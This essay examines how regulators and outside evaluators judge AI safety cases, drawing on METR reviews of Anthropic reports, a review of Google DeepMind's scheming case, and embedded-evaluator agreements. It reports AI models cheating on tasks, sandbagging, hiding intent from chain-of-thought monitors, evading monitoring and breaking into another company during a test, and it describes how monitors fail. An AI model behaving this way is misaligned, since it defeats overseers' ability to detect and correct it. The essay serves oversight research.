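Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this kind of signal can break down, using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample contains about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the website introduced its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

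Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each proposal was tailored to the job. The model answered nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details, giving scores from 0 to 18. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same person, they gave it no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

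| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the website's AI tool |
| Price cut that would improve an applicant's chances as much as a better-tailored proposal* | $26 | $15 |
| Proposals that took more time | Better tailored | Less well tailored, if written with the website's AI tool |
| Did better tailoring predict a job finished with a five-star rating? | Yes | No |
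| Did more time spent applying predict one? | Yes | Yes |

*One standard deviation better.

The last two rows are the most relevant to safety cases. Freelancers who spent more time on an application still tended to do better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals. The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences had stopped being informative.

The earlier link between time and tailoring also held when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person, so it did not arise only because better writers spent longer. However, they had job-quality figures only for hired freelancers and could not see who used AI tools outside the website.

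To estimate the effect on hiring, they modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed the written proposals. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because they paid lower wages. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, which is a larger change than the fall from $26 to $15 in the real data.

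*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, also found that AI tools made cover letters less informative, but it found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. This may be consistent with the simulated change in who gets hired, since employers could fill the same number of jobs with different people. According to the paper, the effects could be worse in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals.

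Overseers of AI may be in that position. Unlike an employer on Freelancer.com, who can look at an applicant's ratings from earlier jobs, an overseer seldom learns whether an earlier safety case was right. But a safety case is much longer than a proposal, and its author may have to answer questions about it or hand over records, and a consistent set of records is harder to invent than a paragraph.

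Producing a misleading safety case may not stay hard. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested autonomous AI research systems, all of which completed pseudoscientific projects within minutes and seldom refused. These projects are closer to a safety case than a job application is, since they include the experiments and analysis that normally make a technical report hard to produce.

### AI-written safety cases

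Researchers have used language models to draft safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists several attempts, including some in which researchers gave GPT-4 the task directly and others in which they had a model fill in a standard template. Much of this work concerns "assurance cases", a broader category that also includes arguments about security or reliability. A generated case can have the right structure but lack evidence for some of its claims.

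In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific support for these uses. According to Yu and colleagues, the two researchers concluded that a definite answer would require further research.

The safety researcher Robin Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, asks whether people produce good assurance cases because they struggle to write them or despite the struggle. If engineers come to understand their system through that struggle, an AI-written case could read better while the system's owners know less about it. That would defeat Lord Cullen's purpose for safety cases, which was for operators to demonstrate safety to themselves.

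Bloomfield also recalls preferring a "worse" safety report. One possible reason, based on costly signalling, is that a rough report may be better evidence that its authors did the thinking themselves. But a developer who knows that reviewers prefer rough reports can ask a language model to write one.

### Can reviewers spot a bad argument?

There seem to be few controlled studies of how well reviewers find flaws in safety arguments, and several related studies measure something else. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies, but their study doesn't show what share of such fallacies a typical reviewer would catch.

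Yu and colleagues had four language models write a total of 960 reviews of four published assurance cases, including those for a medical infusion pump and part of a self-driving car. Because no list of the true flaws existed, one of the researchers rated the reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were. When given detailed instructions, most models scored fairly well on informativeness and coherence. One model, for example, pointed out that the infusion pump's safety case contained no evidence for its claim that the risk of overdose had been dealt with.

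The models' own ratings of the assurance cases mostly agreed no better than chance. The models also sometimes invented parts of a case or failed to list all its duplicated labels, which were among the few errors the researchers knew about in advance. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do much better. But a study like this can't measure how many flaws a model misses without a list of known flaws.

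*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) has a similar limit. It examines whether software can rate AI-generated defeaters as well as experts do, although the experts disagree with one another. Matching their ratings would save time but would not show that the defeaters point to real dangers.

The best recent test of detecting known flaws uses machine learning experiments instead of safety cases. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published papers and made a second version of each with one deliberate flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Anthropic's model Opus 5 saw each pair in both orders and chose the sounder design both times in 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

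A safety case reviewer has a harder job, because there is no sound version to compare the case with. When the models scored each design separately, Opus 5 gave the original a higher score in 68.8% of a sample of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The test makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models found easy, and they estimate that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear flaw.

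When the models chose wrongly, they tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, open or conventional. In one case, a model identified that a procedure leaked information it shouldn't have, but preferred the design because it disclosed the leak. A model reviewing safety cases might similarly reward detail and candour without checking whether the admitted problem undermines the conclusion.

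On a harder set of pairs of designs, models did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when also told the type of flaw. Overseers who use AI reviewers may therefore get better results by asking them to look for particular defeaters than by asking for an overall verdict.

### Can reviewers spot a good argument with little work behind it?

A reviewer with a perfect score on *Tampered ML* could still approve a safety case whose author had barely looked for risks. Suppose two developers each report that five experts spent six weeks trying to make a model help with a cyberattack, and that every attempt failed. One team worked hard for all six weeks, while the other tried a few obvious prompts and spent the rest of the time on other projects. Both documents make an equally good argument, and if their wording is also identical, a reader can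 only guess which team did the work.

*BadScientist* (2025) comes closer to this second problem. One AI agent writes research papers with fabricated content, and other language models decide whether to accept them, using standards based on a 2025 machine learning conference. Another model looks for signs of misconduct. The setup still mixes the two problems, because the papers are meant to be scientifically unsound as well as fabricated. A reviewer could reject one for its poor methods without suspecting that nobody had done the work.

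A cleaner experiment would give several teams the same AI model and different amounts of time to investigate it, perhaps two days or two months. All the teams would write up their work with the same AI assistant. The organisers would keep only the safety cases that contained a valid argument and reported no danger, then ask reviewers which teams had more time. Some reviewers would see only the document, while others could also question the team or read its test records. Comparing these groups would show how much each kind of access helps. No published study seems to have done this for safety cases.

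The Gujarat audits offer some indirect evidence. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Anyone who put all the reports together could have become suspicious of so many narrow passes. But some plants really were just below the limit, so it took a second measurement to tell which reports were false. There are far fewer published AI safety cases than there were audit reports, and they differ a good deal in form, so an overseer would have trouble finding even the general pattern.

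## What reviewers of AI safety cases could and could not check

Since 2025, outside teams have reviewed several real AI safety cases and published detailed accounts of their reviews. Some reviewers could read only published papers, while others questioned the company's staff or tested its unreleased models. Reviewers with more access could check more of the evidence, but even those with the most access took some important facts on the company's word.

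### Google DeepMind's case, read from outside

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked almost entirely from what the company had published. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

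Each member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that early discussion would not narrow what people noticed. Two members later went through one branch of the argument each, step by step, then criticised each other's work and listed the defeaters they found. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails.

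When the reviewers reread their first notes at the end of the project, they found that the combined lists already contained many of the concerns they had spent the following weeks developing. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted more of them. The reviewers thought that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. An overseer could therefore reject an incomplete safety case with much less than four person-months of work.

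The reviewers could not determine what the case covered. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its paper, so they adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident. The company wrote that the case applied to internal deployment, but did not say whether that meant its own laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and scaffolding that might come with it. Without these details a reviewer can't judge how much testing was enough, because a model that helps a few researchers needs a narrower search for dangers than one that works on Search, Android and Chrome.

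To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if the company's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a model without expert stealth would fail a stealth test 95% of the time. If a model *with* expert stealth would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises a 50% belief in the company's claim to 95%. If poor elicitation meant that the stealthy model would fail 60% of the time, the same failure would raise that belief only to 61%. The reviewers did not publish numbers of this kind, because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They used verbal ratings:

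| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the company's tasks. | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measured. | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use. | Weak |

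The safety case depends on the claims about real use, which had only weak support. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine it from different angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful.

The first counter-case was that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, that its tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and that its stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. The second was that the company's comparison between AI systems and supervised human employees was weak, because AI systems work faster, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they may produce more output than people can realistically check.

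The third counter-case comes closest to the problem of hidden effort. The reviewers argued that in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, product tests are never enough on their own, and a company also needs evidence that its organisation and working methods are sound. Google DeepMind's case relied only on tests of the model.

Safety cases in those industries also normally come with a hazard log, a target for reducing each risk, a record of which test supports which requirement, and an estimate of the risk that remains. The reviewers saw none of these. Google DeepMind's paper described three ways a scheming model might cause harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions, but gave no argument that the list was complete. The company could have shown the reviewers any fuller analyses it had done but not published, but they could not tell from the paper whether any existed.

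Some of the criticism may be too strict, because the reviewers applied the standards for a decision to deploy a model and Google DeepMind may have meant the paper as research. They also praised the paper for setting out its argument and some of its own defeaters more explicitly than most public justifications do, and for releasing its tests. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a published test, but rerunning it won't show which dangers the company never tested for.

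### Questioning Anthropic about Claude Opus 4

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) argued that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

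METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes much better access than the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had. METR could read the passages that Anthropic planned to redact, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. It could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, an evaluator that had tested an early version of the model.

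METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist". This was a list of ten assumptions on which METR expected its assessment to depend. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. Four of the assumptions, put more simply, show how much the meaning of a "yes" can vary:

| Assumption | What a "yes" depends on |
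|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model in order to silently weaken a dangerous ability. | What the company did, which somebody there should know. |
| There is no known reason to think that the model's written reasoning is misleading. | What the company happens to know. A company that never checked could truthfully say yes. |
| METR's access is good enough to get about the best performance that the company has seen. | How good the company's own elicitation was. |
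| Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose, and the company ran monitoring that should have detected this. | Whether the company looked. |

Only the assumption about deliberate underperformance requires the company to have searched for a problem. Adding a similar requirement would improve several of the other assumptions. For example, a checklist could require developers to report who looked for reasons to distrust the model's reasoning, how, and for how long, instead of whether they know of any.

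METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that employee's beliefs and Anthropic's answers.

The reviewers then asked for more detail on five subjects. They asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring software, what it had done about early versions of the model that sometimes imitated a deceptive AI described in the company's own research, how much computing power was behind the model, and how training had affected the model's written reasoning. They also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches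 of its safety policy related to sabotage.

The computing figures mattered because Anthropic argued partly that earlier models had caused no catastrophe, so a model only somewhat more powerful was unlikely to cause one. The company gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which measures how much computation would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It later explained more of the method and compared the model's score on a programming test with a projection from early in training. METR could judge whether the explanation made sense, but it could not directly verify the numbers.

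Both documents went through several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic and METR had settled more of the original ones than the drop in the totals. Two of the three significant issues in the final version concerned the strength of the argument. METR thought that the model might hide bad intentions without writing about them, and that it might behave better when it recognised that it was being tested. The third concerned missing information, as Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was low.

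The falling number of issues does not measure additional investigation. Anthropic said its edits after the first draft mainly clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards. A developer can resolve an objection by narrowing a claim or explaining a test more clearly, which makes the document more accurate but finds no new dangers.

The report did disclose some limits on Anthropic's effort. On one test of the model's ability to commit sabotage, the company had tried prompting and small-scale further training. On a second it had used hand-written prompts, and on a third it had done no extra elicitation. It was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability on any of the three. METR thought that very expensive scaffolding, such as software that runs a task 1,000 times and takes the most common answer, might let Opus 4 reliably complete hour-long programming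 tasks, but that this would not make the model dangerous. METR also recommended putting more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, which would make a company's statement that it had found nothing concerning more convincing.

### How a question about training corrected an answer

The most useful result of the 2025 review came from the question about written reasoning. People and monitoring software can check a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing about deception, it may learn to leave deception out of its reasoning and still deceive.

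METR therefore included in its checklist that the model had received no penalty in training for reasoning about scheming, deception or other misbehaviour, and that nobody had directly trained the reasoning to win human approval. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

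In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It said there had been "internal miscommunications" on the subject, which became clear only because of METR's questions. The company had no strict policy against this kind of training, but it had moved away from it in newer models, and it said the work with METR had sped up some of the changes.

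The correction weakened Anthropic's case. The company had argued that a model seemed very unlikely to conceal a hidden motive in many monitored settings without ever reasoning about it in writing. METR replied that a model could learn in training not to mention such motives, and would then need no written plan to hide them. The reviewers counted this among the three significant issues that remained. They still thought serious hidden misbehaviour unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

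A checklist and a follow-up question took very little effort compared with the value of what they uncovered. Somebody at Anthropic presumably knew how the training worked, but the people who first answered METR had incomplete information. The question worked because it prompted Anthropic to look again, and Anthropic then reported an answer that weakened its case. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR would have had only employee interviews to check it against.

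Similar problems recurred in later models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors that passed models' reasoning to the system that scored the models during training. One affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. The other, which went unnoticed for a long time, affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Opus 4.6, mentions neither error.

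If METR had asked about training pressure that March, Anthropic might have given an honest but wrong answer, because its staff could report only what they already knew or what the question prompted them to check. Redwood Research suggested two ways to check. Somebody could read 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring system received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but if 0.01% were affected, the chance would be about 1%. The company could also alter the reasoning in a sample of episodes, change nothing else, and see whether the scores changed.

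As an outsider guessing about Anthropic's systems, Redwood Research estimated that noticing the larger error in the earlier models should have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood Research also noted that Anthropic's risk reports did not rely much on readable reasoning, so these errors don't show that the company was equally careless about the evidence it considered most important. But an overseer would learn more about the developer's effort by asking whether anyone had done the 100-sample check than by asking only whether the developer knew of a problem.

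### The survey behind the Claude Opus 4.6 reports

Most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own had become too easy for Opus 4.6. To rule out that the model could automate AI research, the company therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It surveyed them on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

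METR examined the survey in its March review and again in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's report of February 2026. Much of what weakened the survey was not in the report:

| Fact about the survey | Where METR learned it |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people took part. | The risk report |
| Five people first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic followed up with them. | A separate public document, the model's system card |
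| The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%". | The survey questions, which Anthropic shared privately |
| The opening text told employees that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level. | The survey questions |
| One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short. | Private correspondence |

The answer options alone made the survey unsuitable for showing that a risk was very low, because an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have had to tick the same box. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to change their answers when the company followed up. It read only summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no reason in them to think the pressure had been strong. METR's own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

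METR still agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR (2026) stated that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

METR's March review of the sabotage report drew on similar evidence. METR wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence can support keeping a model on the market, but it is not available when a company decides whether to release one. A reviewer judging the same two reports before release would have had much less reason to agree with them.

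The March review also found weak elicitation. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 had a limited ability to reason in ways that people could not follow. METR replied that Anthropic had not measured this ability with strong methods, such as training the model further to bring it out. METR's own preliminary results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring competently with its written reasoning turned off. Anthropic itself had reported that its elicitation was too poor to trust the results of another test, which measured whether a model could misbehave so rarely that spot checks would miss it.

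METR learned of some other flaws only in private. One test in the report measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made the model look safer on that test, but it also made METR slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments, which might contain errors that nobody had caught.

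In another case, Anthropic had used software to scan its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Staff had then done a basic check by hand, and the unscanned environments did not look more worrying than the rest. With this and other information about the scan, METR downgraded a significant issue to a minor one. The public can see that METR became less worried but can't examine most of the information it relied on.

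METR also had its own evidence about the model's behaviour. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR changed its software and its way of detecting cheating between the two measurements. This comparison and examples from other sources led METR to suspect that Anthropic's assessment had missed further misbehaviour. A reviewer who had read only Anthropic's report could not have made the comparison.

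METR published two versions of its review of the automated research section. The original covers Anthropic's text as METR received it, and the update accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, such as correcting the miscounted survey answer. METR recommends reading the original. This is good practice for judging effort, because a first draft can show how carefully a developer worked before anyone checked it. Revising a safety case after each round of comments makes it more accurate, but also removes some of the errors that would have made later readers cautious.

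### Testing unreleased models at four companies

METR had its widest access when it wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for the report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the company's AI was improving.

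The assessment covered the companies' own use of AI and did not depend on the release of any particular model. METR asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that between mid-February and mid-March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

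In this project, METR did much of the investigation itself instead of reviewing a developer's argument. Its evidence about what the agents could do included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR knew how hard it had tried on these tests, but outside readers had to rely on its account. It had less control over the evidence about monitoring, much of which came from the companies, though a METR researcher carried out one test while working inside Anthropic.

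METR still relied on the companies' statements for some facts about training. It concluded that monitoring the agents' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not *intentionally* trained that reasoning to look legible. A company could say this truthfully and still have trained on the reasoning by accident, as the errors at Anthropic show. METR also had information about the models' design and tested how well they performed without written reasoning, so a mistaken statement would have weakened its conclusion but not necessarily overturned it.

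### What the companies could keep out of print

None of the companies gave reviewers access without conditions. The published reviews describe quite different arrangements:

| Review | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's case | Comment on a draft. |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Check for confidential information. Anthropic asked for no changes. |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Remove sensitive information or veto the whole review. METR reworded one minor issue. |
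| Anthropic's automated research section, 2026 | Remove sensitive information or veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing. |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Withhold or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave the project without any announcement. It could not veto the public report. |

Outsiders can notice a veto more easily than a quiet withdrawal, even though a veto may seem worse. Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout the work that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so if no review had ever appeared, people would have had reason to suspect that the findings were bad. Companies in the four-company pilot could leave at any point before they approved the use of their information, and nobody outside would have known, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. As in Dye's theory of disclosure, outsiders could not distinguish a company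 that withdrew with bad results from the many that had never taken part.

The companies could also redact information, which limited what readers could learn about the evidence. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed a number of interesting details that were less relevant than that. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies could not approve or reject the final text.

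The loss of detail may matter to an overseer even when the overall conclusion is right. Details such as which tests a company skipped, or how long a team spent on a test, could easily count as irrelevant to the level of risk and still be the best available evidence of how hard the company looked for risks.

### What a dishonest developer would have to do

All of these reviews depended to some extent on good faith. When METR announced its 2025 review of Anthropic, its staff wrote that they had to assume good faith for many of the company's claims, and that their practices at the time would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. The later reviews went further in some respects, especially in testing models directly, but none tested whether METR could catch a company that was lying to it.

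The known errors were ones that Anthropic was willing to correct. The company looked again at its training, told METR about the flawed test and explained that one employee had not answered the survey question. It found the fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts for METR, which shows that preparing material for a reviewer can expose a mistake if the company wants to find it. Developers that volunteer for review are probably more honest than average, or at least have less to hide, so their record may be a poor guide to how others would behave if review were compulsory.

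Employee interviews would make deception riskier, but METR had completed only one and would have needed many more. Suppose that one in ten employees the reviewer could interview knows that a checklist answer is false and would say so. One interview would have a 10% chance of exposing the false answer, ten would have a 65% chance and twenty an 88% chance. These odds assume that the reviewer chooses employees at random. A dishonest company could steer the reviewer towards loyal volunteers, so METR's permission to contact other employees privately was still valuable.

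Interviews could also reveal work that a developer skipped, because employees often know what their team did not have time to do. METR designed its interviews to detect false answers. A reviewer more interested in effort could ask which tests the team dropped, how long elicitation took, and who argued for more work. An employee can answer these questions without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

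Records can help a reviewer test those answers, but only if someone examines them carefully. In July 2026, Anthropic described three of its cybersecurity incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence, studied the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The transcripts had not changed, and a reviewer who read them as quickly as Anthropic first did could easily have accepted its first explanation.

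Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This should make it harder for Anthropic to limit the investigation to material that supports its account.

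## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. A reader of a safety case can't tell whether a red team spent all its time looking for dangers or most of it on other projects, but a colleague in the same office probably could, and an embedded evaluator may be able to as well.

The idea gained support quickly in September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them similar access. Later that month six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how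 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and each company chooses its evaluators and negotiates the terms with them.

### What the work looks like from inside

Much of what a document leaves out about effort still leaves traces inside the company:

| Question | What a safety case usually shows | What an embedded evaluator could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests did the team plan and then drop? | Nothing | Early plans, budget requests, messages cancelling the work |
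| Did the team rush? | The date of the report | The times of test runs, set against the release schedule |
| How hard did it try to bring out the model's abilities? | The method and the score | The prompts, the failed runs, the computing bills |
| Did anyone object? | The objections that the authors chose to answer | Earlier drafts, comments, and the people who made them |

Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators with this access can observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They can also talk to employees, who may explain things that aren't in the records. For example, if a log shows that a test ended on a Friday, someone on the team could tell the evaluators that the team had asked for another two weeks.

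Embedding could also help evaluators run better tests of their own. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who had only days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often had to share one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. An evaluator inside the company could start earlier and use the company's own tools.

The two-round example shows how much this visibility could help. Suppose the overseer approves every clean report unless an embedded evaluator warns it that rounds are missing, and that the evaluator does so with probability *q* when the developer has skipped any. A developer that skips both rounds expects 100(1 − *q*), compared with 73.2 for one that runs both, so skipping both is less profitable once *q* exceeds 26.8%, even without a fine. A developer that runs one round and reports two expects 88(1 − *q*) − 5, so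 a chance of about 11% that the evaluator reports the missing round is enough to deter it. Raising the value of approval to 1,000 lowers the probability needed to deter skipping both rounds to 17.8%, because the developer has more to lose.

An evaluator who reads the logs and talks to the team could plausibly do that well. But the calculation assumes an overseer who refuses approval when the evaluator reports missing work, and most AI developers can release a model regardless of what an evaluator writes. Without such an overseer, the only consequences of a negative report are some embarrassment for the developer and any action customers or lawmakers decide to take.

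### The arrangements of 2026

OpenAI had tried a small version of embedding before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. Reuters reported that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. An escort accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not checked the fixes.

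METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, is much broader. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

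Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission.

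Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture a month before the METR agreement. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture bought, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture described its evaluators as a dedicated team that would work alongside Anthropic's own.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access, where an evaluation needs it, to source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible for the work. Each organisation has a separate task, which the newsletter thezvi sets out with long quotations from the announcements:

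| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Length and results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it. | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. | A further assessment of monitoring, agreed only in outline |
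| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. | Six weeks, then perhaps eight more in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training. | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's task is the closest to the problem of hidden effort, because judging the coverage of a set of tests means asking which tests are missing. OpenAI will also give Transluce safety case documents. The planned second stage would cover how test results affect release decisions. However, Transluce cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a company may use its most capable models internally for some time before releasing them.

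Apollo will assess four claims, and at least two depend on how hard OpenAI looked for risks. One is that strong tests and red-teaming do not lead the models to subvert their safeguards, which means little unless the tests were strong. Another is that the models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If OpenAI's monitoring missed most attempts, its records would show few. Apollo can run its own tests, so it should rely less on OpenAI's earlier work.

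Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like" access, and several researchers said the November agreements fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Slack may be the best record of effort in a software company, since people write there about tests they are cutting and deadlines they can't meet. thezvi also notes that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

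The agreements give the evaluators some freedom. METR can set its own priorities and choose what to search for, and how, within the training run OpenAI selected. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. If METR finds nothing in one run, readers will learn little about other runs.

### What the evaluators may publish

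An evaluator may learn exactly how much work a developer did and still be unable to tell anyone. The companies kept different amounts of control:

| Evaluation | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer | OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the evaluators being free to reveal it on their own. |
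| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions of narrowly defined kinds, and METR can question them in public. |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Accenture has more limited publication rights than METR. |
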